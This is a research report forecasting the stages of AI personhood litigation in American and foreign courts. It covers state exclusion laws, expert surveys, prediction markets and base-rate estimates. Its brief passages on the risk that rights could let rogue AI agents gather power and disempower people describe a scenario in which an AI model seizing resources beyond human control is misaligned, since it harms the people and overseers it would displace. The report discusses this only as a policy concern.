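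Child safety is the newest reason given for laws that deny AI personhood. The Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites teenagers who killed themselves after growing attached to chatbots. A sponsor could argue that children need adults, including lawmakers, to state plainly that a chatbot is not a person, and that a chatbot with rights would be harder to shut down. But lonely teenagers don't read state law, and limits on children's use of companion chatbots would protect them far more directly.

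Hoel and Aguirre make a secular case against AI personhood. They think today's neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that almost any right granted to AI would lead to others until machines had disempowered people. They take seriously the danger that AI systems could use property and contracts to gather power.

### The case for waiting

Most critics of these laws do not want to make chatbots legal persons. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) accepts that legal status for today's language models is probably unwarranted, but argues that legislatures should keep the option. It cites work by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who think that advanced agents might behave better if they could own property and sign contracts. An agent with its own goals would have something to lose, and a court could fine it or cut off its computing power. No one knows whether that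 would work, and the article acknowledges that the same rights could help a rogue agent.

The critics have a stronger case about consciousness. When legislatures write scientific findings into law, as in definitions of death, those findings rest on broad agreement. Experts disagree about whether an AI system could be conscious, and a vote in the Ohio legislature will not change the answer. Rost objects that none of the bills he reviewed expires, provides for scientific review, or distinguishes current systems from future ones. He would add a ten-year limit, or require legislators to reconsider the law if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had changed.

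Rost also compares the bills to the Dickey Amendment of 1996, which barred federal money for promoting gun control. He writes that funding for research on gun violence then fell by 96%, although the law did not ban the research. The comparison is loose, since the exclusion bills do not affect anyone's budget.

The complaint that these laws bind later decision-makers is right about judges but not about legislatures. One legislature cannot bind the next, so Utah's ban on legislative grants of personhood would do little to stop a later statute from granting it. Judges are bound until the law is repealed, which would require a majority willing to vote for an unpopular claimant.

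### Which claims survive

"Survives" in this table means only that the exclusion law does not block the claim. Most would still face the obstacles that have defeated claims on behalf of animals and rivers.

| Claim | Idaho and Utah | North Dakota and Tennessee | Ohio's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| State tort claim for an AI's own injury | Blocked | Partly open | Blocked |
| State habeas petition | Blocked | Blocked if the habeas law covers only a "person" | Blocked |
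| Federal constitutional claim | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Company formed elsewhere and run by AI | Survives | Survives | In doubt |
| Challenge to the law itself | Survives if someone has standing | Survives if someone has standing | Survives if someone has standing |

**State tort claims.** If Seth Brunell had sued in a Utah state court, the judge could have briefly dismissed the four entities' claims under the state's law denying AI personhood. A federal court in Utah would have to apply the same law to those claims. In Tennessee and North Dakota, the definition of "person" that excludes AI governs the state code, but much of tort law comes from judges. A lawyer could argue that judges may still recognise an AI as a person under common law, but few would want to do so when their legislature had just excluded AI from the definition.

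Unlike the enacted laws, the non-sentience clause in Ohio's bill would make expert evidence about a model's mind pointless, because the court could not find the model conscious whatever the experts said. The bill would also void any attempt to hold an AI liable, which would end suits that name the AI as a defendant.

None of these laws stops a user from suing over her own loss. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has no law denying AI personhood. According to Kalantry, it dealt with blame-shifting by forbidding defendants to argue that their AI acted autonomously. This meets the main concern of the personhood laws' sponsors without addressing personhood.

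Laws that deny AI personhood add little to the barriers facing state habeas petitions, because courts in New York and Colorado reserved the writ for human beings without such a law. Location could matter more, since xAI runs a huge data centre in Memphis and a petitioner who wanted to sue where the machines are might be subject to Tennessee's definition of a person.

State laws that deny AI personhood cannot block federal constitutional claims, because a state cannot define the word "person" in the Fourteenth Amendment. Such a law also gives claimants a government act to challenge, which they lack when they sue a private developer. A lawyer could argue that Utah's law denies a person equal protection, and a federal court might then have to decide whether an AI is a person, though it would almost certainly decide that it is not.

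**Companies formed in other states.** A ban on AI personhood does not reach a company, even if software makes all its decisions. According to AI Frontiers, none of the four laws addresses whether non-persons can run a corporation. Hoel and Aguirre call those states' position "unstable" for this reason, with Delaware's proposed AI-run company in mind. Someone challenging such a company in Idaho could point out that the statute expressly preserves only entities recognised before July 2022, but would still have to show that the company itself was an "artificial intelligence".

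Ohio's bill is different because it voids the appointment of an AI as a manager of any legal entity. Courts normally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs, so a Delaware company would have a good argument that Ohio could not undo its appointments.

The Nonhuman Rights Project and a local lawyer, Joel Ban, challenged Utah's statute in a January 2025 complaint. They said the law stops courts, "now and in the future", from recognising a right in anything that isn't human (Nonhuman Rights Project, 2025). They argued that this violated the state constitution's separation of powers and guarantee of open courts, among other clauses.

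In reply, the Office of the Utah Attorney General's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support Thereof* (2025) argued that the law only codified an old principle and that the challengers had suffered no injury. The state also cited a new law that took effect on 7 May 2025 and ended an exception for plaintiffs who sue in the public interest. According to Liebman, the judge dismissed the case on 8 May because it was not a dispute a court could decide. The Regulatory Review later described the case as pending, but Liebman cites the dismissal order.

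The ruling left the constitutional question open, and the state's motion suggested that it might arise in a dispute over a pet trust. Utah lets people leave money in trust for a pet. If a relative contested such a trust, the pet's side might have to assert a legal right, which would put the ban at issue. A judge who wanted to save the trust could hold that one narrow right does not amount to "legal personhood". That would fit Kurki's bundle view, and it would also leave room for an AI to have one narrow right.

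A chatbot's guardian would have a harder time than a pet's trustee. Under the new Utah law, anyone who asserts another party's constitutional rights must show that the other party also has standing. The guardian would have to prove that the chatbot was injured before he could challenge the law that bars it from having rights. His case might also go before a three-judge court, which the state has created for suits that call state laws unconstitutional, according to KSL's *Utah's new constitutional court bill triggers wave of lawsuits*.

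### Could federal law sweep the statutes away?

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for an end to state-by-state regulation of AI and directing the Commerce Department to list state laws that burden AI companies too heavily. An executive order cannot override a state statute by itself, because that takes an Act of Congress or a federal rule that Congress has authorised.

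The exclusion statutes are also unlikely targets. The four enacted laws cost developers nothing and may save them legal fees. Ohio's bill is a more likely target because it would make owners supervise their systems and require developers or owners to report serious accidents. Even if Congress displaced all of these laws, AI systems would again be objects under the common law, as they are in the other 46 states. Congress could help claimants only by granting AI systems rights or legal status. A federal exclusion could hurt claimants much more than any state law can.

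### Delay, diversion and provocation

The statutes will hardly affect stage 1. A user who believes her chatbot is about to die is unlikely to check state law before filing, and a clerk will accept her papers anyway. Stage 2 may come sooner, because a judge who can cite a statute can write a shorter refusal.

Lawyers will respond more to these laws. Arguing in Utah for a new kind of legal person carries a higher risk of sanctions than it did before 2024, so a funded group will probably file in California or another state without a ban. The bans will move such a case more than delay it, with little inconvenience to the group, because the main developers are already in California. They will delay judges from granting rights in the states that have them, though those states were never likely to go first.

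There is also some evidence that these laws provoke lawsuits. The Nonhuman Rights Project challenged Utah's law within nine months of its taking effect. Davis writes in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed* that the bill's sponsor had cited the group's case for Happy the elephant as a reason for the law, so the group's earlier lawsuit had helped bring about the law it was now challenging. Florida's ban on rights for nature also failed to keep two lakes and a marsh out of court. A similar suit over AI could reach an appeals court without a ruling on whether any machine has a mind, because the judges would only have to decide what a legislature may forbid.

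## What do existing forecasts say, and how far can they be trusted?

No published forecast seems to cover AI personhood claims through all five stages of litigation. Experts have estimated when digital minds will exist and how the public will respond to them, and users of forecasting sites have estimated the odds of AI rights and personhood. The best-known forecast that asked only whether a suit would be filed was a bet on the site Polymarket, and bettors could have filed the suit themselves.

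### The survey of 67 experts

Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The participants were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, seven professional forecasters, and four people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad asked them to count only digital minds with at least roughly a human's capacity to benefit or suffer, so their estimates are probably lower than they would be if any conscious machine counted.

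| Digital minds exist by | Median estimate | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| 2030 | 20% | 25.5% |
| 2040 | 40% | 39.8% |
| 2050 | 50% | 48.8% |
| 2100 | 65% | 62.6% |

Estimates differed widely by profession, which the averages don't show. For 2040, the median was 50.5% among researchers on digital minds, 50% among the AI specialists, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the seven forecasters. Seven people are too few to prove much, but it is a little worrying that those who forecast for a living were the most sceptical.

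Caviola and Saad warn that they probably overrepresented people who find digital minds plausible or important. Most participants reported some connection to effective altruism, the LessWrong forum or AI safety. Those communities may amplify belief in digital minds, or people may come to believe in them by studying the subject, and the survey results cannot distinguish between these explanations. The AI researchers whom Dreksler and colleagues surveyed gave a similar median of 25% for 2034, but that survey had no human-level threshold, so Caviola and Saad's participants were probably more confident.

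For most of the questions about society, participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and then describe the world ten years later. The median estimate was an 88% chance that at least 10,000 digital minds would persistently claim to have good or bad experiences. The median was 80% for demands for legal protection from harm, and 70% for demands for civil rights such as self-ownership, legal personhood or the vote. The means were 11 to 13 points lower because some participants gave much lower estimates.

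Ten thousand is a low threshold for software, since one popular companion app could reach it. A developer could also prevent that by training its models not to ask. The participants were less sure how people would respond. In the table, "spread" is the width of the range containing the middle half of the answers.

| Ten years after the first digital mind | Median | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
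| Share of citizens who favour basic protection from harm | 50% | 51.7% | 33.5 points |
| Share who favour civil rights as well | 30% | 32.3% | 25 points |
| Chance that digital minds' rights are a top-five contentious issue in US politics | 37.5% | 43.5% | 58.8 points |

Only a tenth of participants expected a majority of citizens to support civil rights. The experts had no common view on the political question, where their estimates had a spread of almost 59 points. The 37.5% estimate also depends on a digital mind arriving by 2040, which the same group thought only 40% likely. Multiplying the two gives about 15%, a rough figure that leaves out the possibility of a political fight over machines that feel nothing.

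Caviola and Saad also asked whether efforts to make AI safe and efforts to prevent mistreatment of digital minds would mostly conflict (1) or mostly help each other (7). The median was 4 and the mean 4.3. Some participants pointed out that monitoring and shutdown could harm a sentient system, while others thought a well-aligned system would need less coercion. A score of 4 stood for both "neutral" and "uncertain", so the result does not show that the experts expected the two effects to cancel out.

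None of these questions was about courts. The date of the first digital mind matters most for a stage 5 ruling that protects an AI system for its own sake. It matters little for claims of commercial capacity or for stages 1 and 2, which Seth Brunell's suit has already reached.

### Rights and personhood on forecasting sites

Four public questions come closer to litigation. The broadest is *Will AI be given legal rights or be protected from abuse* on Metaculus, a site that combines probabilities submitted by volunteers. It covers anywhere in the United States before 2035. A yes is much easier to reach because either legal rights or protection from abuse would count. On that wording, a city bylaw against tormenting robots might be enough, even if it, like animal cruelty laws, granted no legal personhood.

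The other three are on Manifold, where users trade with play money. *Will some AIs have a right to own property* covers the United States before 2050. A federal or state law, a court decision or an agency regulation could resolve it as yes, even if the right was heavily restricted. The terms exclude companies that use AI, so Delaware's proposed artificial intelligence company would not count. Of the four questions, this is the closest to stage 5 on the commercial route, although a legislature could settle it without a court case.

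Manifold's *When will a US court first rule that an AI is legally a person* covers both natural and juristic persons and accepts a ruling from any American court, even one that a higher court later overturns. If a court invented a new category of "AI persons" with only some rights, the people running the question would judge whether the AI had most of the usual rights, such as making contracts, suing and owning property. A ruling that let an AI system hold a bank account and nothing else would therefore reach stage 5 without settling this question.

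Manifold's *When will US Supreme Court hear a case on AI legal personhood?* requires the Court to agree to hear, or rule in, a case that explicitly addresses whether AI systems can be legal persons or own property. Copyright disputes in which the AI itself claims no ownership, such as Stephen Thaler's, do not count.

| Question | Site | Forecast | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights or protection from abuse before 2035 | Metaculus | 22% (middle half 12–35%) | 213 | December 2024 |
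| Right to own property before 2050 | Manifold | 29% | 23 | December 2024 |
| First US ruling that an AI is a person | Manifold | 2053 (expected date) | 15 | April 2025 |
| First Supreme Court case | Manifold | 2020s 10%, 2030s 45%, 2040s 25%, 2050s 17%, later or never 3% | 6 | April 2026 |

These odds are between eight months and two years old and may have moved. Three of the four predate Brunell's suit.

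The Supreme Court forecast is hard to believe. It implies a 97% chance of a hearing before 2060, but the Court accepts only about one petition in a hundred. It declined to hear Thaler, and it has never taken a case about an animal's personhood. It also prefers questions on which lower courts disagree, and so far no court has sided with an AI system. The probability that a hearing comes later or never should be far higher than 3%. The market apparently has only six traders, so one person's guess could account for most of the price.

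Manifold advertises that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability. But that figure can only come from questions that have already closed, most of which had nearer deadlines. A trader who bet correctly on a ruling in 2053 would wait almost 30 years to collect play money, so few people have a reason to correct a bad forecast.

### The Moltbook lawsuit

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a social network where AI agents post and humans are only supposed to watch. Polymarket soon let people bet real money on whether a Moltbook agent would sue a human by 28 February. A "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 14 cents implies a chance of about 14%.

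The price swung widely. PredictLab's *The Silicon Litigant* (2026) gave it as 14% in January. *Can An AI Agent Actually Sue You?* describes a jump from 19% to 45% in one day. On 1 February The AI Times put it at roughly 40%, with trading volume up more than 3,000% in 24 hours, and Wallstreetcn's *How far is it from AI agents suing humans?* (2026) reported that it had already touched 100%. The 70% in MEXC's *Polymarket Gives 70% Odds That an AI Agent Will Sue a Human* dates from about the same time. These reports do not fit a steady climb, so the price probably spiked and fell back at least once.

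The rules, which Struct reproduces alongside a record of the trades, were easy to meet. A US court had to receive a lawsuit in which a plaintiff "identified in the filing" as a Moltbook agent made legal claims against a human. The court did not have to recognise the agent as a person, because "the filing itself is sufficient". A human could file for the agent if the papers clearly named or described it as the plaintiff or the real party in interest. A case would still count if a judge dismissed it the next day. Demand letters and arbitration would not count. Nor would a suit by a human posing as a bot, unless court records or credible reporting confirmed that the plaintiff was an AI system.

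In all, 1,372 traders made 9,011 transactions worth $663,000. The last trades priced "yes" at 99.9 cents. One buyer paid about $3,330 for shares that could earn a profit of about $3, which makes sense only for someone almost sure how the question would settle.

It is less clear what convinced the traders. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook Mirror* describes a viral post in which an agent said it had sued its owner for emotional distress and unpaid overtime after having to debug code around the clock, and claimed to have hired an AI lawyer. On 2 February Artificial Lawyer mentioned "what appeared to be a lawsuit" but named no court and gave no case number. Neither a court record of the suit nor Polymarket's official resolution has come to light. The final price is good evidence that traders expected a "yes", but weaker evidence that anyone filed a suit, because the rules also allowed "a consensus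 of credible reporting" to settle the question.

If somebody did file in February, stage 1 came a few weeks before Brunell's suit. Brunell's case would not have counted because he sued a company rather than a human, his four entities had no known link to Moltbook, and he filed four days after the deadline.

It would also have been very hard to show that an agent had decided to sue and was not just following its owner's instructions. Fortune (2026) reports that security researchers found about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.6 million registered agents. One of them, Nagli, said he had told his own agent to register a million users. He could also edit any post on the site, and said nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written one. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Moltbook: After The First Weekend*, looked for the instructions owners had given their agents. Most of the few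 he found amounted to "go viral" or "be crazy", and he guessed that humans were behind most of the agents' more sustained projects.

### How a bet can cause a lawsuit

Suppose a trader had bought 10,000 "yes" shares at 14 cents each, for $1,400, and then paid the $405 fee to file a complaint in federal court in an agent's name. If Polymarket settled the question as "yes", the shares would pay $10,000, a profit of almost $8,200. If other traders had thought the lawsuit more likely, the shares would have cost more and the profit would be smaller. At 70 cents a share, it would be about $2,600. Buying so many shares would also push the price up, so the real profits would be lower than these figures.

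People who bet on "yes" can file a lawsuit themselves, but people who bet on "no" cannot stop anyone from filing one. A low price for "yes" is therefore unstable whether or not any AI agent has a grievance. *Can An AI Agent Actually Sue You?* reports that traders noticed this at the time, and the article that MEXC reposted predicted that an advocacy group, a researcher or a law firm would engineer a test case. There is no evidence that anyone with a stake in the bet filed a suit, but the rules gave "yes" bettors a financial incentive to do so.

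Such a person might be deterred by the risk that a court will impose sanctions for a frivolous filing, or that a betting site will act against customers who influence the result. *Kalshi Seeks Dismissal of $15 Million Lawsuit Over Election Bets* (Curcio, 2026) reports that Kalshi, a rival of Polymarket, suspended the Senate candidate Mark Moran for trading on his own campaign. Moran sued Kalshi in response. But a trader who asks a friend to file a lawsuit would be harder to spot than a candidate.

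Odds on later stages would be harder to manipulate. A trader can bring about stage 1 alone, and can probably bring about stage 2 by requesting an emergency order that a judge has to answer. But a filing fee alone won't get a trader a contested case, an appellate decision or a grant of rights. Polymarket's traders were betting on the stage that is easiest to manipulate.

### What the odds are worth

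In the resolved Metaculus question *In the 2021 AIMS survey, what percentage of US adults agreed*, 30 forecasters underestimated support for giving sentient AI legal rights. Their median was 15%, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from 8% to 25%, but the actual figure was 37.2%. Metaculus gave the group a score of −20.5, below the zero it gives for treating every possible answer as equally likely.

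AIMS leaves out people with no opinion, which may explain part of the miss, but counting them would probably lower the result only to about 30%, still twice the forecast. The forecasters clearly underestimated public sympathy for AI, so the 22% forecast for rights or protection before 2035 might also be too low. I would not raise it much based on one survey question, though, especially as support has since fallen.

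Loosely worded questions cause disputes even when everyone can see what happened. At the 2026 Super Bowl, the rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics during Bad Bunny's halftime show. Steptoe, a law firm, describes how a Kalshi market with more than $47.3 million in trades led to a dispute over whether she had "performed". In July two traders sued Polymarket over a question on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by the end of May. According to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market*, they allege that the site settled the question as "no" although Strategy had disclosed a sale.

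A prediction market's reliability also depends on who settles the question. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that a staff member decides at Kalshi, while at Polymarket holders of the cryptocurrency UMA vote, and the losing side forfeits its stake. Voters therefore have a reason to guess how others will vote. That may work for an election result, but the meanings of "AI agent" and "legal person" are far more open to dispute.

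Heavy trading doesn't fix these problems. According to Blockworks, the election forecaster Nate Silver argues that when little solid information exists, news coverage and market prices can reinforce each other and push the odds closer to certainty than the evidence justifies. The Moltbook market fits that pattern, since reporters treated its rising price as news about AI when the price mostly reflected how easily somebody could file a lawsuit.

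The 22% from Metaculus should get the most weight because 213 people contributed to it, but it covers protection from abuse as well as rights. The 29% for property rights has clearer terms but far fewer traders. Both forecasts are consistent with a grant of rights being unlikely in the next decade but not remote by mid-century. The Supreme Court odds should get almost no weight. A more useful question would require a case number and a judge's written answer to a claim made for the AI system itself, and would bar anyone involved in the case from betting.

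## When is each stage likely to be reached?

Lawyers for both sides will probably argue over an AI system's rights or duties in an American court by the early 2030s, and an appeals court will probably decide such a claim by 2035. A ruling that protects an AI system for its own sake is unlikely even by 2045. These estimates rest on simple arithmetic and a good deal of guesswork, so readers who disagree with a guess can replace it and recalculate.

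### Starting from similar cases

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new case to help estimate its outcome. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2013) describes three steps: choosing the class, finding out how its members turned out, and placing the new case among them. The class has to be large enough to give meaningful statistics, but its members also have to be comparable.

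Flyvbjerg illustrates the method with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who joined a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months. Then one of them asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The expert had known about the other teams but hadn't considered them when he made his own guess.

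The method is harder to apply to AI litigation because, as Flyvbjerg concedes, good comparisons are scarce for unfamiliar technologies. Britain's transport department could use 172 completed projects to predict cost overruns on roads. The closest comparison for AI systems is the Nonhuman Rights Project's American habeas cases, which cover ten animals or groups of animals in seven states. None has won, though Hawaii's highest court has yet to rule.

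### When will a contested case come?

Stage 3 depends mainly on how often lawyers bring such claims. The constant-rate formula turns a yearly rate into a probability:

P = 1 − exp(−rt)

P is the chance of at least one event, r is the average number of events a year, and t is the number of years. "Exp" means 2.718 raised to the power in brackets. NIST's *Exponential*, part of the US standards agency's engineering handbook, uses the same formula for the failure of components. Suppose a water main bursts once every five years on average. With r = 0.2 and t = 5, the chance of at least one burst in the next five years is 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. It is below 100% because some five-year periods have two or three bursts and others have none.

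No lawyer is known to have sued on an AI system's behalf, so r can't be calculated directly. One possible estimate comes from the animal campaign, in which 13 years passed between Steven Wise's book and the Nonhuman Rights Project's first petition. One event in 13 years is a rate of about 0.08 a year.

The lack of any such suit in the four years since ChatGPT came out suggests another estimate of the rate. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, recommend a formula for events that have not yet happened. After T years without one, the chance of another t years without one is T/(T + t). With T = 4, the chance of at least one lawyer's suit in the next four years is 50%. The formula implies an average rate of 1/T, or 0.25 suits a year. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula works badly when the record is short and there was good reason to expect a long wait.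 Both are probably true here, so 0.25 is the upper value.

If a year passes between the filing and the argument, a lawyer would have to file within the next three years for both sides to argue a case by the end of 2030. The chance of that is 21% at the lower rate, or 1 − exp(−0.08 × 3), and 53% at the higher rate. The chance that both sides argue a case by the end of 2035 is 47% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher rate.

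### From filing to appellate decision

An appeals court rejected the petition for Tommy the chimpanzee after one year, while the petition for Happy the elephant took three years and eight months to get a ruling from New York's highest court. Most other cases fell between the two, including one in Colorado that took 19 months (Cheyenne Mountain Zoo, 2025).

Trial courts can be much quicker than appeals courts. According to Famous Trials' *The Animal Rights (Personhood) Trials*, a Connecticut judge dismissed a petition for three elephants on 26 December 2017, six weeks after the filing, but the appeals court did not rule until 2019. *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh* (Kunselman, 2026) records that a Pennsylvania judge dismissed the Pittsburgh Zoo case in February 2026 and that the appeals court agreed on 5 October. The appeals court took the case off its argument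 list and decided it in a few pages.

On this record, a suit filed in January 2028 could produce an appellate decision between early 2029 and late 2031. An estimate for stage 4 must also account for uncertainty about when the suit will be filed. At the lower rate and Happy's pace, the chance of a decision by the end of 2030 is 3%, because a lawyer would have to file within the next four months. At the higher rate and a pace of 18 months, close to Colorado's, the chance is 46%.

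A user without a lawyer could reach stage 4 sooner by appealing a short refusal like the one Seth Brunell received in Vermont. If judges rule on one such claim a year, one in ten rulings leads to an appellate decision, and an appeal takes a year, that adds about a 10% chance by the end of 2028. The estimates below exclude these appellate decisions because an appeals court could decide such a case in one sentence by noting that the claimant is not a lawyer.

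### How much the starting assumption matters for a grant

Stage 5 has no past successes from which to estimate its likelihood, but Laplace's rule of succession can still give an estimate. After s successes in n trials, the rule puts the chance of success in the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). After ten losses and no wins, that gives the next case a chance of 1/12, or about 8%.

Each loss makes the next slightly more likely, so the chance of losing all of the next ten cases is 11/12 × 12/13 × 13/14 × … × 20/21, which simplifies to 11/21. The chance of at least one win is therefore 10/21, or about 48%. Sevilla and Erdil get the same fractions for an imaginary region that has gone ten years without an earthquake.

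Most lawyers would rightly reject the 48% estimate. Laplace's rule starts from a uniform prior, which means that before any results are seen, every success rate from 0% to 100% is treated as equally likely. The rule therefore gives the first chimpanzee petition a 50% chance of success. In *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Tom Davidson calls this the rule's main problem and says that it usually makes unprecedented events look too likely.

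Davidson's remedy is to choose a lower chance of winning the first case, 1/M, based on similar cases or common sense. After N losses, the chance of winning the next case is 1/(N + M). (This formula is from his footnote and makes the first chance exactly 1/M. The version in his main text adds 2 to the denominator.) After ten losses, the chance of at least one win in the next ten cases is 10/(M + 19).

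| Chance given to the first case | Chance for the next case after ten losses | Chance of at least one win in ten more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 8.3% | 48% |
| 1 in 20 | 3.3% | 26% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.9% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

The same ten losses are compatible with estimates from 1% to 48%. Davidson had the same problem in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, where he estimated when AI would match people at virtually any cognitive task. His estimate depended more on the chance of success he assumed for the first trial than on any other input.

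For American claims, a chance of 1 in 100 seems about right. A judge would have to depart from a very old rule that legal rights of this kind belong to human beings, so 1 in 20 seems too high. But two judges in New York and one in Michigan have sided with the animals in dissent, which would be surprising if the true chance were 1 in 1,000.

### Ten losses for much the same reason

Laplace's rule also assumes that the trials are independent, as coin tosses are. Ten friends who all checked the same weather app give you only one forecast. The animal cases are somewhat dependent in the same way. The Colorado Supreme Court wrote that courts had denied every one of the group's petitions "for the same or very similar reasons". In Pennsylvania, Kunselman wrote that "chattels have no right to the Great Writ" and adopted the trial judge's whole opinion as the appeals court's decision. That judge had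 relied partly on other states' rulings and had left the matter to the legislature.

The ten cases may have tested only two questions: whether "person" in a habeas statute covers animals, and whether judges should extend the common law to them. Suppose the next ten suits for AI systems also raise only two separate questions. Replacing ten with two for both the past and future cases makes the chance of a win 2/(M + 3). Under Laplace's uniform prior, that chance falls from 48% to 40%. With a first-trial chance of 1 in 100, it falls from 8% to 2%. A sceptic gives each question a small chance of success, so the overall chance depends heavily on the number of questions.

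Wins would also come in clusters, because the cases would share legal grounds. Once one court had accepted an AI claimant, lawyers in other states could cite the ruling, and a second win might follow within a year or two.

The Nonhuman Rights Project took about 12 years to bring its ten cases. If the first serious suit for an AI system arrives in the early 2030s and others follow at a similar pace, courts will have decided about ten by 2045. The chance of a protective grant in the United States by then is therefore between 2% and 8%, before adjusting for the differences between AI systems and elephants.

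### What is different about AI claims

The table shows how much each difference should change the estimates for protective claims. A figure of 1.3 raises an estimate by 30%, and 0.9 lowers it by 10%. The figures are judgements, not measurements.

| Difference | Yearly rate of lawyers' suits | Chance of a protective grant by 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap filing | × 1.1 | × 0.9 |
| Fast AI progress | × 1.3 | × 2 |
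| Exclusion statutes | × 0.95 | × 0.9 |
| Systems that argue for themselves | × 1.1 | × 1.2 |
| All four together | × 1.5 | × 1.9 |

Filing is cheap, so people can bring complaints without a lawyer. A few of these complaints may attract a lawyer who takes over the case. More will lose quickly, and developers will be able to cite those rulings in later cases, which slightly lowers the chance that a court will grant an AI system personhood or rights.

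**Fast AI progress.** More capable systems will give users more reason to sue and experts more to testify about. Laplace's rule assumes that the underlying chance stays the same, which surely won't be true over 19 years of AI development. The experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad put the chance of a digital mind by 2040 at 40%. But better chatbots have not made Americans more likely to think that any AI is sentient, and support for AI rights has fallen, so more than doubling the estimate from Laplace's rule seems hard to defend.

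Four states have statutes that exclude AI systems from legal personhood. These would do little to delay litigation, because a funded group can sue in California instead. A similar statute would have a far larger effect if Congress passed it.

**Systems that argue for themselves.** Courts have denied chimpanzees legal personhood on the grounds that they cannot bear legal duties. That argument is weaker against a system that can speak, but judges will discount most of what a trained system says, and a model that told the court it had no interests would lose its case.

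Together, these effects increase lawyers' suits by about half. But perhaps a third of those suits will be withdrawn, as the Colorado River's was, or settled before both sides argue. The two corrections cancel out, so the rates stay at 0.08 and 0.25. The range for a protective grant rises from 2–8% to about 4–16%.

### Commercial capacity

Claims for commercial capacity lack even a poor reference class. The closest example so far is Air Canada's attempt to blame its chatbot. The number of disputes should grow as companies let software agents buy and sell, and a single constant rate would not capture that growth. NIST suggests using a different constant rate for each period.

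I assume 0.05 to 0.15 contested claims a year until the end of 2028, and 0.12 to 0.35 a year after that, when agents will handle more business and Delaware may have its AI-run companies. The lower rates give 2 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.12 = 0.34 expected claims by the end of 2030, so the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.34), or 29%. The higher rates give 1 expected claim and a 63% chance. About half of these disputes will probably settle before an appeal, because companies that sue each other over money usually have less interest in a precedent than campaigners do.

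A grant depends on a legislature first letting AI systems hold money or property, and legislators have practical reasons to hesitate. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank describes some in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, an owner could divide a business among many of them and leave little money in each for victims to collect. Capital requirements for each entity would then achieve little. Pooling the risk would not help much either, because one defect in a shared model could cause harm through all of them at once.

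Even so, a legislature might prefer an agent that can pay damages to one that can't. There is an estimated 15% to 40% chance that some American legislature will take this step by 2043. If one does, there is an estimated 80% chance that a court will recognise the new capacity within two years, because the first dispute over an agent's money would raise the question. Together, these estimates give a 12% to 32% chance of court recognition by 2045. Manifold's traders put the chance of an AI right to own property before 2050 at 29%, but the market's terms don't require a court case.

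### Courts outside the United States

The estimates for contested cases and appeals group all other countries together, at three-quarters of the American rates. There are far more courts abroad, and some, such as Ecuador's, make it much easier for an outsider to bring a case. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, and most of the money for AI welfare work seems to be in the United States or Britain.

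A protective grant is more likely abroad than in the United States, because judges in Argentina, Pakistan and Ecuador have already ruled for animals. A first-trial chance of 1 in M, with M between 20 and 100, seems fair. There are no known losses for AI systems abroad, so if ten claims are brought there by 2045, the chance of at least one win is 10/(M + 9), or between 9% and 34%. These figures include no adjustment for AI progress, which would raise them, or for shared legal grounds, which would lower them. The estimated chance of a commercial grant is one and a half times as high abroad as in the United States, because many more legislatures could act. President Milei's proposal for AI-run corporations in Argentina suggests that one of them might act early, though a company run by AI would not by itself count as stage 5.

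### The estimates

The ranges below are this report's own estimates, made in December 2026. Each gives the chance that the stage occurs by the end of the year shown. The lower end comes from the more cautious assumptions and the upper end from the bolder ones, with some rounding.

| Claim and place | Stage | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective rights, US | 3, contested case | 8–22% | 20–50% | 45–85% | 75–95% |
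| | 4, appellate decision | up to 12% | 3–45% | 35–80% | 70–95% |
| | 5, grant | under 1% | under 1% | 1–4% | 4–16% |
| Protective rights, other countries | 3, contested case | 5–15% | 15–45% | 40–80% | 65–95% |
| | 4, appellate decision | up to 10% | 2–40% | 25–75% | 60–95% |
| | 5, grant | under 1% | up to 3% | 3–14% | 9–34% |
| Commercial capacity, US | 3, contested case | 10–25% | 30–65% | 60–90% | 85–95% |
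| | 4, appellate decision | up to 7% | 5–30% | 30–70% | 60–95% |
| | 5, grant | under 1% | up to 2% | 3–8% | 12–32% |
| Commercial capacity, other countries | 3, contested case | 7–20% | 20–55% | 50–85% | 80–95% |
| | 4, appellate decision | up to 5% | 4–20% | 25–60% | 50–90% |
| | 5, grant | under 1% | up to 3% | 4–12% | 18–48% |

No range goes above 95%, even where the formulas give 99%, because the formulas leave out events such as a long halt to AI development or a federal law that ends these suits. The figures for grants before 2035 assume that courts will decide at most one protective claim by 2030 and about three by 2035.

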